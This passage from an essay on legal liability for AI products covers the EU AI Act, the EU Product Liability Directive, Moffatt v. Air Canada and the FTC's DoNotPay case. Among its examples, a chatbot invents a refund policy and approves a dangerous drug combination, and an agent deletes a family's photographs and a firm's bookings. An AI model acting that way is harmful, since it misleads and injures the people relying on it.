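The exemption is fair to a developer that sincerely intended its ban. But the job applicants had no part in the agency's decision to ignore the ban, and they now depend on a provider that may be unable to test its system properly. Article 25 separately requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information the provider needs, but a developer that has banned the use has little reason to sign such an agreement.

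The agency in this example rebuilt a product around a new task. It is less clear whether a manager who pastes 40 CVs into an ordinary chatbot one afternoon has changed its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems and agents can be hard to identify. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

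### Defective software and foreseeable use

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), counts software as a product, whether a company charges for it or gives it away. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a recital in the directive treats AI developers as manufacturers.

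A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, who it is for, whether it can keep learning, and its reasonably foreseeable use. A developer therefore can't escape liability just by telling users not to ask medical questions. If the developer knows that many users ask them anyway, such questions are foreseeable, and the warning is only one of the circumstances the court considers. Not every possible use is reasonably foreseeable, though. A developer can easily foresee a patient asking about a painkiller, but probably not a surgeon taking instructions from a chatbot during an operation.

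The directive covers only some kinds of loss.

| Example | Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A patient takes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice | Injury | Yes, if the product was defective |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Private data | Yes, if the product was defective |
| An agent deletes a car rental firm's bookings | Business data | No |
| A chatbot invents a refund | Money only | No |
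| A lawyer's invented citations cost a client her case | Money only | No |

Wrong advice raises a further problem, because a recital to the directive excludes information from the meaning of "product". In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that an Austrian newspaper wasn't a defective product, even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's developer could argue that a wrong dose is also just information. The patient could reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's words, while the chatbot's software produced the dose. The patient's argument seems better, but no court has ruled on it under the new directive.

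The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 moved forward by one day. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an injured patient in a country that misses the deadline would have to rely on existing national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

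### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen. It says yes, and she suffers serious bleeding. She must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

She would have trouble proving a defect from one conversation. Under the directive, once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if she shows an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. For high-risk systems, breaching the AI Act's accuracy duties may count as such a breach once those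 duties apply.

If the case is still too complex for her to prove, she can win by showing that a defect or causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the chatbot asked about other medicines and she left out the warfarin.

A developer can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes an injured user. It also can't avoid liability by showing that the product was sound at launch if a later update under its control introduced the fault. It can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to argue about hallucination, which researchers have documented for years.

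The directive doesn't specify how often a product may fail. If a chatbot gives safe answers to 99.9% of such questions, a court has to decide whether people are entitled to expect more.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

People who lose only money have to rely on other law. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow refunds for completed travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

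Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy through the link.

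In February 2024, Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more trustworthy than another. Rivers awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

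Moffatt v. Air Canada is a good precedent against companies that blame their chatbots for wrong answers, but it doesn't bind other courts or show how the law would treat open-ended use. Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares, which was its intended use. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place around the time of ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. The result would have been less certain if Moffatt had asked whether a heart condition made it dangerous for him to fly, or if Air Canada had shown that it tested the chatbot's answers carefully.

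### False claims about what a product can do

A company can also break the law by exaggerating what its product can do. Raji and colleagues explain that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading claims about a consumer product without showing that the company meant to deceive. The claim can be implicit, as when a product's design suggests a function it lacks.

In September 2024, the FTC brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the complaint, the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check its quality. DoNotPay settled, agreeing to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming without evidence that its service performs like a professional. No court ruled on the allegations.

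This approach avoids much of the difficulty with open-ended use. The FTC only had to establish whether the company had evidence for the purpose it advertised, and didn't have to identify every purpose the product might serve. But a company that promises little can avoid such a case even if its product often fails.

Raji and colleagues argue that consumer protection, product liability and warranty law already reach products that don't work. US sellers of goods, for example, usually implicitly promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purposes, although a buyer can recover only roughly what she paid. They concede that, as of 2022, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict in the United States. Courts doubted that software was a product and treated most losses from it as purely economic. It was also hard to say how much testing was enough, because no amount can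 guarantee software without bugs.

One of these obstacles weakened in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. EU law draws a similar line between software and information.

The argument by Raji and colleagues works best for products that fail at their basic job, and it sets aside rare failures that no developer could foresee. The failures of a general-purpose assistant often fall between the two. If an assistant failed at legal research, a court would first have to decide whether legal research is one of its ordinary purposes.

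### Dividing fault

Several companies may have contributed to one wrong answer. In the warfarin case, one company might have trained the model, while another wrote the instructions, connected a database of medicines and sold the chatbot. Under the EU directive, if both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves. If her loss is €100,000 and the court puts 20% of the fault on her, for example because she ignored a clear warning, it can reduce the award to €80,000. Mistakes by a third party, such as a pharmacist who approved the advice, don't reduce the award.

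This means the patient doesn't have to work out which company caused the error, but the companies still do. The model's developer isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the chatbot's design or from the other company's instructions. The evidence could easily be ambiguous, as in the car wash tests, where a template that always worked on its own never worked inside one longer prompt. The developer could blame the prompt, and the company that wrote it could reply that a sound model should handle ordinary instructions. To test either claim, an expert would need the exact model, prompt and documents from the day of the error, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by the time of the trial.

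The companies can try to agree in advance, by contract, who pays for an error. A large developer may be able to insist that a small customer pays, even if the developer is better placed to prevent the error.

### Whether liability discourages useful products

The main worry about open-ended liability is that a company pays for the harm its product does but receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a free chatbot's health answers are worth €5 million a year to users and cause €1 million of harm. The company earns €400,000 from them, and could halve the harm by spending €200,000 on better checks.

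Without liability, the company has little financial reason to pay for the checks. With full liability, the checks save it €300,000, but it would still lose €300,000 a year, so it may block all health questions. Users would then lose a service whose benefits exceed its costs by €4.3 million. Some might search the internet instead and do no better, like the control group in the Oxford trial.

The worry is more serious for free products than for paid ones, because a company that charges can recover the €300,000 from users who gain far more than that. It also depends on how broadly courts interpret foreseeable use. A developer can test and insure against common questions about medicines, but it can't easily set a price for every use that a court might later call foreseeable. The directive limits the exposure by excluding business losses and purely financial ones, which also leaves many people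 with no claim under it. Its effect on which products companies offer is unknown, because it applies only to products that reach the market from December 2026.
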